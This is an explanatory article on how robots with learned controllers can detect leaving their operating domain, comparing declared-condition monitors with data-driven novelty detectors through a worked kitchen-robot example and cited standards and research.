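# Checking declared operating conditions and detecting unfamiliar inputs: two ways for a robot to know it has left its operating domain

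## What are an operating domain, a condition monitor and a novelty detector?

A robot with a learned controller gets its behaviour from training data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its developers can test it only under some conditions, such as a certain range of light, a few types of floor and a limited number of people nearby. Good results are much better evidence of how the robot will perform under those conditions than under others. Once the robot is at work, somebody may dim the lights or spill water and put it in conditions the tests didn't cover. Runtime monitors are programs that run alongside the controller and raise an alarm when the robot's circumstances have moved too far from the familiar ones.

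Engineers build such monitors in two ways. A *condition monitor* checks whether each condition that the developers declared in advance still holds. A *novelty detector* scores how much the robot's current inputs differ from the training data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold learned from data. The two are easily confused because they would often raise an alarm at the same time.

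The kitchen robot and all its figures are invented for illustration. It has wheels and one arm, and it carries cups and plates from the tables in an office kitchen to the dishwasher. A neural network turns its camera images into movements. The robot's developers declare that it works between 150 and 1,000 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface), on a hard, dry floor, with at most two adults and no children within reach of the arm.

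### The operating domain

The declared conditions make up the robot's *operating domain*, the conditions under which a system is meant to work and for which its developers have argued that it is safe. Standards call this the operational design domain, or ODD. The concept comes from automated driving. SAE International, an engineering association, publishes J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. Its first edition, published in January 2014, used the term "driving mode" for a type of driving, such as merging onto an expressway or moving slowly through a traffic jam. The revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), replaced many uses of that term with "operational design domain", which could also cover geography, weather, traffic, speed and time of day. The definition in SAE International's *J3016*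 (2021) adds the required presence or absence of certain features of the traffic or the road, the same kind of condition as "no children within reach".

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE International leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined, so that two engineering teams can read the same definition differently. Shakeri's remedy is to write the domain as a finite set of statements, each of which compares one attribute of the surroundings with a value. For the kitchen robot there would be six:

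- light ≥ 150 lux
- light ≤ 1,000 lux
- floor type = hard
- floor wet = false
- adults within reach ≤ 2
- children within reach = 0

The robot is inside its domain at time *t* when all six statements are true (S₁(t) ∧ … ∧ S₆(t)). A *domain exit* is the moment when at least one of them becomes false while the robot is operating. Shakeri distinguishes the statements from the domain they specify, because the domain may be an infinite set. Infinitely many kitchens satisfy the six statements above, including some with a dog in them.

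The dog is an *unforeseen condition*, a circumstance that matters to safety and that the designers neither declared nor analysed. A better-drafted declaration would cover the dog, but not every unforeseen condition. *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard ISO 34503, gives developers a taxonomy of attributes to declare: scenery elements, which stay in place; environmental conditions, such as weather and illumination; and dynamic elements, which move. A developer who declares a broad attribute also declares everything beneath it, so "hard floor" alone would include wet tiles. The word "dry" in the kitchen robot's domain excludes them. ISO acknowledges that no practical definition will cover every attribute of the place where the system ends up, or everything that occurs there, so it calls for an objective boundary and a safe manoeuvre for when the system leaves its domain.

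Boundaries can also include duration. ISO gives the example of a domain that allows up to two minutes of heavy rain. SAE International also accepts that a brief change, such as a short stretch of road with faded lane lines, need not count as an exit. The kitchen robot's developers could write "below 150 lux for more than two seconds", so that a passing person's shadow does not stop the robot.

Aviation regulators adopted the concept, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the operating domain of a whole system from that of its learned component, which is usually narrower. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, applied this distinction to a drone that stood in for an air taxi and looked for people on its landing site. The drone as a whole could fly at up to 100 metres and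 15 metres per second, with its camera tilted by up to 45 degrees. For the network that detects people, they declared a domain of 20 to 50 metres, at most 10 metres per second and at most 10 degrees of tilt. At 80 metres, the drone is within its own domain but outside that of its person detector, because people cover fewer pixels when seen from higher up. The kitchen robot would need the same distinction if it could also drive to its charger in the dark using a laser scanner.

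EASA defines the component's domain by the range of each parameter, the distribution of values within that range, and the dependencies between parameters. ISO gives an example of a dependency in which a car may drive at 70 km/h on a dry day and at 40 km/h in rain. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) includes distributions as well as ranges. It describes the design of a ground camera system that spots intruding drones. The paper first declares physical conditions, including intruders between half a metre and one metre in size, and then restates the domain for the learned component in terms of the image. Objects should measure between 20 and 400 square pixels, with 95% of them at 100 or below, and should appear evenly across the picture. A single image can fall outside a range, but a departure from a distribution only shows over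 a long run of images, so a monitor that looks at each reading separately will not detect it.

There is less agreement on how a developer should arrive at all these numbers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that EASA's approach is based on the two domains but gives developers no further guidance on defining them. Road-vehicle engineers usually start from driving scenarios, whereas *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai and colleagues, 2023) proposes starting from the parameters of the data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out the more basic difficulty that developers mostly turn to machine learning because nobody can specify the domain well. *From Self-Adaptation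 to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) extends the concept from vehicles to computing systems in general. It argues that all software has such a domain, whether or not anyone has written it down, and that a learned part makes the domain hard to state precisely in advance.

### Two monitors and where their limits come from

A condition monitor and a novelty detector can measure the same quantity, but their limits come from different sources. Suppose both measure the average brightness of the kitchen robot's camera image, on a scale from 0 to 255. An engineer finds in tests that the edges of cups vanish below 40 and writes that limit into the specification. This is a declared condition, and the program that enforces it is a condition monitor. A colleague builds a novelty detector by computing the brightness of every training image, finding that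 99% of them lie between 70 and 210, and setting the alarm at those two values. At a brightness of 55, the novelty detector raises an alarm but the condition monitor does not. If the team adds evening images to the training set and recomputes the range, the novelty detector's limits change, while the condition monitor's limit stays at 40 until somebody changes it and gives a reason.

The drone of Torens and colleagues carried both a condition monitor and a novelty detector. The condition monitor checked four properties of each camera image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) against fixed limits meant to discard very dark or blurred pictures. For the novelty detector, the team counted how often each value of these properties occurred in the training images and checked each new image against the resulting distribution. Most novelty detectors use more complex data than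 brightness, including the activity inside the network, so their scores don't correspond to any property that an engineer could have named beforehand.

The distinction is not sharp. Torens and colleagues chose their declared limits using engineering judgement and the available training data, so some of the limits partly reflect that data. They still count as declared because a person fixed them in advance and they do not change when the data change.

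In machine learning, an input that does not come from the distribution that produced the training data is called *out-of-distribution*, or OOD, and novelty detectors are often called OOD detectors. OOD inputs are not necessarily the same as inputs outside the declared domain. EASA distinguishes between the two; according to Torens and colleagues, its guidance requires developers to monitor for both.

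The monitors also come from different fields. Dependability engineering, the discipline of building systems that tolerate faults, has long used runtime monitors to verify safety properties that experts derive from a hazard analysis. This works well where sensors can measure the relevant state and experts can express the hazard as a rule. The concept of a declared domain was added later, from automotive safety. Machine-learning researchers started from the problem that neural networks tend to perform well on data like their training data and worse on other data, often with no drop in confidence. They looked for statistical signs of unfamiliar input without starting from a list of hazards. Dario and colleagues find that the two lines of work have developed largely in isolation. They also distinguish a third target, inputs outside the *model scope*, which is the set of inputs on which a particular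 trained model gives acceptable outputs, regardless of its training data. Novelty is at best a rough proxy for error, because a network can handle some unfamiliar inputs and fail on some familiar ones.

### Checking conditions and checking behaviour

Both monitors check the robot's operating conditions or inputs, not its behaviour. A different kind of program enforces limits on behaviour, such as a rule that the arm must stay below half a metre per second when a person is near. Aviation has a standard design for such programs, ASTM F3269, which Torens and colleagues summarise. In this design, a safety monitor checks the outputs of a complex function and hands control to a simpler recovery function if they cross a preset limit. Torens and colleagues found little discussion of using the same architecture to guard the inputs, and their work extends it to do so.

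Either check can fail while the other passes. The kitchen robot may keep to every speed limit in near darkness, or swing its arm too fast in perfect light. Swinging too fast is an error by the controller, whereas darkness is only a condition in which nobody has shown the controller to be reliable. Dario and colleagues similarly contrast monitoring a declared domain with traditional safety monitoring, since performance may drop outside the domain without anything dangerous happening.

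Published domains do not separate conditions from behaviour very well. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle restricted to a military base, to daylight and to 25 miles per hour. The first two limits are conditions, and the third is behaviour. The drone's declared domain also includes its own speed, because fast flight blurs the images on which the detector depends, making speed one of the conditions in which the learned component works. A practical test for telling the two apart is whether the robot can get back within the limit by itself, as it can by slowing down when it is too fast, but not when the floor must be dry and is wet.

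### Fallback and safety case

The *fallback* is what the robot does after an alarm, such as slowing, stopping, retreating or asking a person for help. In driving, SAE International uses the word for the response to a system failure or a domain exit. At Level 3, where a person stands ready to take over, the car issues a request and can keep driving for at least several seconds. At Level 4, the car must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, which is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. SAE International treats driving and fallback as distinct functions, and a system may be capable of one but not the other. The distinction matters for a learned controller because the fallback has to work in the conditions where nobody has shown that the controller does. A kitchen robot that relies on the same network to find its way out of a dark room gains little from the alarm.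 Stopping can also cause harm, for instance when the gripper is holding a pot of hot coffee above somebody's lap.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated context. For the kitchen robot, the claim might be that it injures nobody while it clears tables. The context is the declared domain. Without it, the claim would have to hold in every environment. The evidence includes test reports and hazard analyses, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them to the claim. According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, developers of autonomous vehicles have to show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If they cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the defined conditions,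 they may have to narrow those conditions.

A team deciding what to install on such a robot therefore has three questions to answer. Which kind of monitor can support the safety case, in which the University of York includes detection without prescribing how it should work? Which kind can detect the dog, or anything else nobody thought to declare? How should the team combine the two, when one may signal a stop while the other does not? Torens and colleagues and Dario and colleagues both worked on aircraft landing, so their results apply to a robot on a kitchen floor only by analogy.

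## How does a monitor check declared conditions on a robot?

The kitchen robot's developers declared a minimum light level of 150 lux. To enforce it with a program, they have to decide what the robot should measure, how far to trust each reading, and how long the light must stay below that level before it counts as a violation. They then have to combine the result with the checks on the floor and on people to reach a single decision about whether the robot should continue.

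### Building the light check

The robot depends on the light that falls on the cups and plates, but it has no sensor there, so the developers need a substitute measurement. They could use the brightness of the camera image, as Torens and colleagues did on their drone, but many cameras lengthen the exposure as a room darkens, so the picture can stay bright while it becomes noisy and blurred. Suppose they mount a light sensor on the robot's head instead. They dim the room in tests, find that the robot starts to misjudge the edges of cups a little under 150 lux, and set the limit there.

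Suppose the sensor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 lux. If the alarm went off below 150 lux, the declared minimum, just over a quarter of the readings taken at a true 145 lux would come out above 150, and the monitor would raise no alarm even though the robot had left its domain. The developers therefore set the alarm at 175 lux, which is 25 lux, or 3.1 standard deviations, above the minimum. The monitor then accepts only about one in 1,000 readings taken at a true 150 lux, and about six in a million taken at a true 140 lux.

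The margin causes false alarms. At 160 lux the robot is still inside its declared domain, but nearly every reading falls below the alarm level. Even at 200 lux, about one reading in 1,000 does, which at ten readings per second means a false alarm roughly every two minutes.

Requiring the reading to stay below 175 lux for two seconds removes most of the false alarms at 200 lux, because a single stray reading no longer triggers the alarm. But the robot now reacts two seconds later, and at half a metre per second it drives a metre into the dark in that time. The two seconds span twenty readings, and any reading above 175 restarts the clock and delays the alarm further. At a true 150 lux, just under 2% of two-second windows contain such a reading.

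These calculations hold only if each error is independent of the last, which isn't true of a badly calibrated sensor that adds 20 lux to every reading. At a true 150 lux, its readings scatter around 170 and more than a quarter of them exceed 175. Only about one window in 500 then contains twenty low readings in a row, so the persistence rule that suppressed false alarms also suppresses the real one. In a formal model, Shakeri treats a condition as either true or false at a given moment, and leaves measurement error and the duration of violations to later work.

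### The same rule in temporal logic

Engineers can write the finished check in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a software library that turns such statements into running monitors. For the kitchen robot, the alarm condition would be:

H[0, 2] (light < 175)

H stands for "historically", and the numbers in square brackets give a window in seconds, counted back from now. The alarm goes off if the sensor has read below 175 lux at every moment of the past two seconds. The library defines H using a simpler operator, "once". A condition has held historically if its opposite was not true at any moment in the window.

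Because H refers only to the past, the monitor can evaluate the rule immediately. The language also has operators that refer to the future, for rules such as "when the light fails, the robot must stop within three seconds". Nobody can tell whether the robot has kept that rule until it stops or the three seconds are up. The library rewrites such rules to refer back from the end of the window, so the verdict arrives up to three seconds late. This delay is acceptable in a test report but makes the verdict much less useful as a warning.

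Besides true or false, the library computes a *robustness* value, which measures how far the readings are from changing the verdict. For the light rule, it subtracts each reading in the window from 175 lux and takes the smallest result. If the readings range from 160 to 170, the value is 5 and the alarm condition holds. A single reading of 181 would change the value to −6 and turn the alarm off. A robot could use the value to slow down as the alarm gets closer, before it has to stop.

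Finally, the monitor combines the checks. Every condition has to hold, so a single failed check means the robot has left its declared domain. The combined robustness is that of the condition closest to failing or, if any have failed, the one furthest past its limit. This works badly when conditions have different units, because 5 lux and 30 centimetres cannot be compared without choosing a scale for each, and a condition such as "floor wet = false" has no natural distance.

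Temporal logic can also express the dependencies between parameters that aviation regulators ask for. The developers might require at least 300 lux whenever a person is within reach, written as the implication "person near → light ≥ 300". They also need rules about the sensors, such as one requiring every reading to be recent. Without that rule, if a cable comes loose and the last reading of 300 lux stays in memory, the light check will pass in total darkness.

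When a monitor reports that a robot is inside its domain, it has checked only the attributes listed in the specification. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, the system may operate at any value of an attribute that the specification doesn't mention. A stricter specification could forbid anything it doesn't list, but the monitor would then need a way to detect unlisted things.

### Running the rules on ground robots

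Rule-based monitors for ground robots are well established. Many connect to ROS (Robot Operating System), a widely used framework in which the parts of a robot's software exchange messages. A monitor can read the messages that contain the light level or the robot's position and check them against its rules. The RTAMT library connects to ROS in this way, and Yamaguchi and colleagues demonstrate it on service robots. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) extends monitoring and enforcement to ROS 2 "actions", which are longer tasks such as driving to a table.

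Software engineers call the general technique runtime verification. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) contrasts it with exhaustive methods, which try to prove that a property holds for everything a program could do. Such proofs are rarely feasible for a robot in an uncertain environment. Runtime verification examines only what the robot actually does, but gives precise answers about that behavior.

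Some of these systems check commands rather than conditions. Before executing a driving command, the mobile robot in *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty* (2024) sends the command and its sensor data to a digital twin, a software counterpart of the robot, which tests the command against a set of safety and performance properties. If the command passes, the robot executes it. Otherwise, the robot takes new readings and computes another. The design keeps the properties outside the monitoring program. A condition monitor would benefit from the same separation, because developers could then change the light limit from 150 to 180 lux without rewriting the program that enforces it.

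Any monitoring tool evaluates the numbers it receives, so a correct rule gives a wrong result if the light sensor is in the wrong place.

### What the robot can and cannot sense

The kitchen robot's light sensor is on its head. When the arm reaches under a shelf for a cup, the head may be in 400 lux while the gripper is in shadow at 60 lux. The light check passes easily, even though the robot is working in light that its developers never tested. Adjusting the 25-lux margin would not help, because the sensor is correctly measuring the light at the head.

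Shakeri's model could handle this problem, since it assigns each attribute a value at a particular time and place. For monitoring, however, it uses the vehicle's current position and describes a place by two coordinates. That is enough for a car on a road, but the robot's head can be directly above its gripper, which gives both the same coordinates. The developers could put a second sensor on the wrist, or estimate the light from the part of the camera image that shows the gripper.

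Light is still one of the easier conditions to check, although it needs a sensor in the right place. Position and speed are even easier, because a robot with a map can usually locate itself to within a few centimetres and wheel encoders measure speed almost directly. Floor type is harder because no common sensor directly measures whether a floor is hard or wet. Wheel slip reveals a wet floor only once the robot is on it, so to stop at the edge of a puddle, the robot has to recognise the puddle in a camera image. Developers can avoid part of the problem by marking carpeted areas on the robot's map, which lets the robot check for carpet using its position, but the map will not show spills.

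The conditions about people are the hardest to check. The declaration allows two adults within reach and no children, so the robot has to find every person, count them and judge their ages. A laser scanner at ankle height might count legs but can't measure age. A height limit of 1.4 metres would classify a seated adult as a child and a tall twelve-year-old as an adult. In practice, the developers would use a neural network trained on images of people. The condition monitor would then depend on a learned component, even though they installed it because they could not fully trust a learned controller.

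*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) explains why monitoring a perception network differs from ordinary runtime verification. In many systems, the monitor can read the true state and compare it with the rule. A perception monitor doesn't have the true answer while the robot is working. If the network reports no children, the monitor can't compare that with the actual number of children, so it can look for errors only indirectly.

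Checking several camera frames helps a monitor less when the same obstruction partly hides a person in all of them. Suppose the person detector misses a visible person in 2% of frames, and the monitor fails only if the detector misses the person in five frames in a row. If the misses were independent, the monitor would fail with probability 0.02⁵, or about 3 times in a billion. But a person half hidden by a cabinet looks much the same in each frame, and the detector misses them in all five. If such people account for half of the 2%, the monitor misses one person in 100, however many frames it collects while they stand there. That is about three million times the rate for independent misses.

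Cheng and colleagues list four indirect ways to detect perception errors: comparing different sensors, applying knowledge of the domain, comparing results over time, and examining the network's own decision process. The five-frame check compares results over time, which works against errors that come and go. To see behind the cabinet, the robot needs a camera the cabinet does not block, such as one on the ceiling. A second camera on its own head would be blocked too. Knowledge of the domain could also help if the robot treated the space behind a cabinet as possibly occupied until it had looked there.

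Waiting for more frames also makes the monitor slower to detect a problem. Cheng and colleagues describe a car whose perception runs at ten frames per second, so five frames take half a second. They point out that the car keeps moving between the time its perception misses a person and the time the monitor detects the error.

### Checking conditions stated in words

Training a separate detector for each condition takes a lot of work. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, might replace many of them. The developers would write "the floor is wet" and ask the model whether the image shows it. If the declaration changed, they would edit the sentence rather than collect new training images.

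Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested this idea for automated driving. They listed 232 conditions, based partly on the ISO taxonomy, including road markings, weather and situations such as a hard-to-read sign. They collected ten images of each and asked four models, none trained for the task, to name the conditions. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised 73% of the conditions, OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised 72%, and Molmo-72B, an open model, recognised 45%.

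Ünal and colleagues conclude that 73% is not enough for a sensor on board a vehicle, because the vehicle could switch on its automation in conditions it was not designed for. They recommend the models for work that people can check afterwards, such as auditing a route before anyone drives it. The test was also fairly easy, since each image showed its condition unambiguously and most were daytime images. But all four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

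The result depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a plain list of the conditions, it recognised 40% of them. Splitting the list among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for signs, raised this to 59%, and adding step-by-step instructions for each expert raised it to 73%. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer lowered the figure to 36%. A team using such a monitor would have to treat the prompt as safety-critical and repeat the tests after every edit.

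Each image had only one label, so this test could measure misses but not false alarms (reports of a condition the image did not show). A second test measured both, using street scenes with fewer and more familiar elements, such as roads and standard signs. Gemini found 97.7% of the elements, but 29% of its reports were wrong. GPT-4o found 92.2%, and 18% of its reports were wrong. Ünal and colleagues prefer GPT-4o because a false report can trigger an unnecessary stop, which is dangerous in dense traffic. In a kitchen, an unnecessary stop is usually harmless, so the developers might reasonably prefer Gemini, which misses fewer elements.

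These figures are only a rough guide for the kitchen robot because they come from road images. The researchers also left people out of the test because specialised detectors already handle them well, so the test doesn't cover the condition that most needs checking in the kitchen.

Speed is another obstacle. The best prompt used about 24,000 tokens (word fragments) per image and submitted the image five times. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) describes a small monitor that runs between 5 and 20,000 times faster than one based on an external foundation model. It uses a simple linear calculation to read a robot's progress through a task from the internal activity of the model that controls the robot. However, it detects only that the robot is falling behind, not conditions such as a wet floor. A kitchen robot could run its light check ten times a second and send its worded questions to a large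 model every few seconds, provided that the conditions in those questions change slowly. Wet floors usually do, but a child can run in through the door between one set of questions and the next.

### Tracking the assumptions of the robot's algorithms

The checks described so far give a yes or a no. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, use similar checks to estimate how well the robot will do. They start from the premise that every algorithm rests on assumptions. For example, a program that maps a table from a camera image may assume that the image has a certain brightness, the table is flat and nothing on it moves by itself. The designers list the assumptions and write a small checker for each. They also add a few "progress checkers", which measure things like average speed or the share of the task completed, to catch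 the effects of assumptions they missed.

The robot then compares the current pattern of results with patterns from past runs, including runs in which the designers deliberately broke some assumptions. It predicts its total time as

predicted time = t + C · η

where t is the time already spent, C is the time the rest of the task would take if every assumption held, and η is how much longer than that the most similar past runs took. Suppose a robot arm has spent 60 seconds and has ten moves left at nine seconds each, and that similar runs took three times as long as planned. The prediction is 60 + 90 × 3 = 330 seconds, which is too slow for a limit of 300. Different past runs give different values of η, and the weighted share of them that meet the limit is the estimated probability of success.

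Cao and colleagues tried this on two simulated robots that navigated mazes and on a real Sawyer arm that arranged nine coloured blocks on a table. In one of the simulations, a robot drove to its charger through four mazes, 41 times in each. The more violations the checkers detected per unit of time, the longer the robot took, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) had used the same simulation for the first version of the method.

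The arm had 30 training runs and 30 test runs. In 20 of each, the researchers altered camera settings such as hue and brightness. In a further run, they changed hue and brightness after 54 seconds, and the predicted probability of success fell quickly. In another, a person moved each block away just as the arm reached for it. The checker for moving objects was not working properly, and the predicted probability based on assumptions alone stayed too high. The progress checkers revealed the problem after 30 to 40 seconds. On a simulated robot with a damaged wheel, the checkers detected the violation, but the damage was worse than anything in the past runs, so the robot kept predicting success for some time.

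A weighted estimate can let a robot continue when one condition fails, whereas a strict combination of checks would stop it. In one ordinary run, the room's lighting changed slightly by accident, and the brightness checker reported a violation. The robot still predicted success because other checkers found all the blocks and past runs had included similar cases, and it finished in under a minute.

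The percentages themselves were less reliable. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich found that the predicted probability of success differed from the actual success rate by an average of 9.2 percentage points for the simulated driving robot and 24.4 for the real arm. They then trained a second model to estimate the probability that the first prediction was right, rather than the probability that the task would succeed. Its estimates were off by only 0.7 and 2.6 points. A standard statistical correction of the original predictions did about as well, with gaps of 0.7 and 1.8 points, but it did not improve how well the arm's predictions separated successes from failures. That score stayed at 0.774, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

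The method has two further limits as a safety monitor. First, it predicts only whether a robot will finish on time, which a robot can do even after hitting somebody. Second, it requires algorithms whose assumptions a designer can list, such as the Sawyer arm's conventional mapper, planner and controller. The kitchen robot instead uses a network that turns images directly into movements. Its developers can list what they tested, but not what the network depends on.

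### When the list of conditions grows

The kitchen robot has six declared conditions, but a real robot would need many more. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that labels such as "indoor operation" are too broad because they omit variables that directly affect risk. Its list includes the robot's configuration, its tools and payloads, the kinds of object it handles, how it may touch them, how close people are and who is supervising. If the developers fit a new gripper, their tests with the old one no longer support the claim.

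Each additional condition needs its own checker, which means more code to write. In the simulated driving task, Cao and colleagues wrote about 1,100 lines of code for the robot's behaviour and more than 2,700 for its self-assessment. They left out the check on the camera's position and angle because it was too difficult. Each checker also adds false alarms. If each check raises one false alarm in 100 hours, independently of the others, a robot with 40 checks will stop unnecessarily every two and a half hours on average.

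Some checks may be unnecessary. Cao and colleagues found that violations tended to occur together. For example, a noisy camera also made the robot appear to move wrongly. When they used only one group of checks at a time, each group separated success from failure well once the robot was a tenth of the way through its task. The sensor checks were particularly useful for the effort they took. These findings are weaker support for leaving out safety checks, because a check that adds little on average may be the only one that responds to a rare hazard.

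The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of conditions. Ten attributes with three levels each need only ten checks, but they produce 59,049 combinations, and no team will test them all. Suppose the developers tested the light limit on a matt floor in an empty room, and tested two adults in bright light. If the robot then meets two adults on shiny tiles at 180 lux, every check will pass, even though nobody has tested that combination. The monitor can confirm that each value is within its limits, but its overall result is only as reliable as the assumption that the conditions don't interact.

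In some tasks, engineers can state that assumption precisely. Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026), in *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, monitor a robot that patrols a labyrinth and has to revisit every part before its information about that part becomes too old. A single monitor for the whole labyrinth would be very hard to compute, so they compute a small one for each part and require all of them to pass. They prove that, under certain independence assumptions, the small monitors together give the same result as the single large one. In a kitchen, light, reflections and people are not independent in this way. The developers can write extra rules for the interactions they know about, such as a higher light limit when somebody is near, or declare a narrower domain in which they have tested the difficult combinations.

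## How does a novelty detector decide that an input is unlike the training data?

A novelty detector represents the robot's input as a list of numbers, scores how far that list is from the lists for a set of reference inputs, and compares the score with a threshold. The brightness detector described earlier used a list with only one number. More advanced detectors use longer lists and other measures of distance, and these choices determine which unusual inputs the detector can respond to.

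### Limits on single properties

Suppose the kitchen robot's developers extend the brightness detector to also measure each image's contrast, colour saturation and amount of edges. For each of the four properties, they compute the range that contains the middle 99% of the training images, and the detector raises an alarm when an image falls outside any of these ranges. If the properties were independent, 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, of ordinary images would cause a false alarm. At ten images per second, that is one false alarm about every two and a half seconds. To keep the total at 1%, each range has to contain 99.75% of the images, and the developers need thousands of images to estimate such extreme limits.

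The same method works on values inside a neural network. Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that records the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the whole data set, adds a small margin, and flags any input that takes a neuron outside its range. No image in the data set can trigger this monitor, but one badly exposed image in the set can permanently widen a range. A single range also includes any gaps in the data. If the training images come from bright mornings and dim evenings, an image of intermediate brightness lies within the range even though the data contain nothing like it. Some monitors therefore sort the data into clusters and give each cluster its own ranges.

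An engineer can easily interpret an alarm from such a detector, because it includes a property's name and value. But the detector checks each property on its own, so it cannot detect an unusual combination of ordinary values.

### A distance that accounts for correlation

Suppose that brighter training images also tend to show more edges, with a correlation of 0.8. Direct sunlight on the lens then washes out an image, making it 1.5 standard deviations brighter than average, with 1.5 standard deviations fewer edges. If both features are normally distributed, 99% of each feature's values lie within 2.58 standard deviations of its mean, so the image easily passes a separate check on each feature. But hardly any training images were both this bright and this short of edges.

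The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input lies from the mean of the reference data, taking into account how the properties vary together. For two properties, its square is

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

where a and b are the two deviations in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation. For the washed-out image, this gives

D² = (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5

If the two properties are jointly normal, 99% of images have a squared distance below 9.21. The washed-out image has a higher squared distance, so the detector raises an alarm. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations high on both properties has a squared distance of only 2.5. The two properties stay close together in the training data, where their difference has a standard deviation of 0.63. In the washed-out image they differ by 3, which is 4.7 times that standard deviation.

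With more properties, the formula becomes D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ). Here x is the list of values, μ is the list of their means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each property varies and how each pair varies together.

The limit of 9.21 is correct only if the data are normally distributed. Cheng and colleagues warn against assuming this for neuron values, and suggest more cautious bounds such as Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. But without the assumption, the developers know only that at most 9% of images can have a squared distance of 22.5 or more. To guarantee that at most 1% of images exceed the limit, they would have to set it at 200, and the washed-out image would pass. Taking the threshold from data, by the method explained below, is usually better.

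### Reconstruction error

The Mahalanobis distance treats the reference data as one cloud around a single mean. An *autoencoder*, a neural network trained to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer, can learn more complicated shapes. The middle layer has room only for the regularities of the training images, so the network should reproduce similar images well and other images badly. The score is the difference between the image and its reconstruction, averaged over the pixels.

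Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, tested this idea on handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder on 30,000 images and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training errors. It accepted all 100 test digits and flagged all 100 letters. They then retrained it without the digits 2, 3 and 5. It failed to flag 83% of the images of these three digits, presumably because it could reconstruct them from strokes it had learned from the other seven.

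A redesigned network with only seven values in its middle layer reduced these misses to 8% but raised false alarms on 8% of the familiar digits. In their last version, Rausch and colleagues ran a digit classifier on both the image and its reconstruction and raised an alarm if the two answers differed. This version missed none of the unseen digits but raised false alarms on 20% of the familiar ones.

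The rates come from a few hundred toy images and would be different for a robot's camera, but the kitchen robot could fail in the same way. Pixel by pixel, a child standing at a table differs much less from an adult than a car park differs from a kitchen. A detector that flags every car park may reconstruct the child too accurately to flag the image.

### Setting the threshold

A percentile of the training scores is a poor threshold if the detector was fitted to the same data, because ordinary new data will tend to score higher. *Conformal calibration* uses separate data and gives a guarantee about false alarms without assuming a normal distribution.

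Suppose the developers record 199 normal runs of the kitchen robot and do not use them to build the detector. Each run's score is the highest that any of its images received. The developers want false alarms in at most 5% of normal runs, so they set the threshold at the 190th smallest score. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) gives the general rule that, for n calibration scores and a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here k is 200 × 0.95 = 190.

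The proof assumes only that the next normal run is *exchangeable* with the calibration runs, meaning that all orders of the 200 runs are equally probable. The new run's score is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. To exceed the threshold, it must be higher than at least 190 of the calibration scores, which puts it in one of the top ten places. The probability of this is 10 in 200, or 5%, and ties can only lower it.

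The guarantee needs at least 19 runs for a 5% target. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score, and with fewer it is infinite, so the alarm never goes off. The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have recorded, so with one particular set of 199 runs, the true rate will usually lie between about 2% and 8%.

Developers also have to choose whether to calibrate the threshold on single images or whole runs. If they calibrate single images to a 1% false-alarm rate, a one-minute run at ten images per second will produce six false alarms on average. Calibrating on whole runs avoids this, but a single threshold then has to be high enough for the most unusual moment of a normal run, such as reaching deep into the dishwasher, so an odd input while the robot is crossing an empty floor may stay below it. Several recent detectors therefore use a threshold that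 changes during the run. They compute the average score of successful runs at each moment and add a margin wide enough that the desired share of runs stays below the threshold from start to finish. This helps most when runs have similar timing. If the robot waits ten seconds for somebody to move, the detector will compare its later scores with averages from the wrong moments.

The proof does not cover unusual runs, so it gives no limit on how often the detector misses them. If the developers replaced the score with a random number, the new run's number would still be equally likely to take any of the 200 places, and the false-alarm rate would still be 5%. But the detector would also raise no alarm in 95% of the runs in which a child comes within reach of the arm. The developers can estimate the miss rate only by testing the detector on examples of the event it is meant to detect.

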